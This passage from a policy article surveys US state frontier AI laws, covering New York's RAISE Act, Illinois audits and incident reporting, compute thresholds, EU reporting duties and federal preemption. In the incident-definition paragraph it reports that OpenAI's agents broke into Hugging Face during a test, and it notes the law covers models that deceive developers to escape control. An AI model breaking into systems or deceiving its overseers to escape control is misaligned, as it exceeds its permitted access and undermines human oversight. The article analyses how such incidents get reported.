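New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Illinois will require audits, safety frameworks and incident reports from January 2028 (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). Developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. The state will receive the full audit reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. That would be an improvement on METR's study of Anthropic, in which Anthropic decided what everyone else could see.

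Under an Illinois bill, private auditors will check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. This is easier to establish than whether the company's models are safe, but less informative. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, the industry group TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and it passed the state House 110 to 0.

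All three laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Only a handful of models exceed this today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The EU's threshold for its rules on general-purpose models is ten times lower, so it covers more models. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules because the worst result of including too many models is some unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also leave out a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, and a training threshold doesn't count that.

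The definition of an incident may be a bigger gap. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the Illinois law covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a controlled test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in caused no mass casualties. It isn't clear that a company would have to report a similar break-in.

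LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a legal analysis of that incident, warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for similar events. It finds that the EU's duty to report also has important limitations, and urges regulators to interpret the law in light of its purpose so that such incidents don't go unreported. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report by Bengio and colleagues, the European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act was due to begin only on 2 August 2026, so there is little experience of how strictly the Commission will interpret that duty. Researchers most need reports of near misses, because a register limited to catastrophes will contain no data if, as we hope, none occur.

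Congress has not passed a law that replaces the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas where the two camps agree. On 19 November one of its sponsors released an outline under which stricter state laws would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though the full text wasn't yet public. Companies want a single national standard because they would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states.

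The White House has opposed even modest state rules. In February 2026 it called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to try again. At a debate in Washington in December, he criticised a proposal to block state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If such a freeze covered incident reports and Congress required none of its own, companies could leave three years of near misses unreported.
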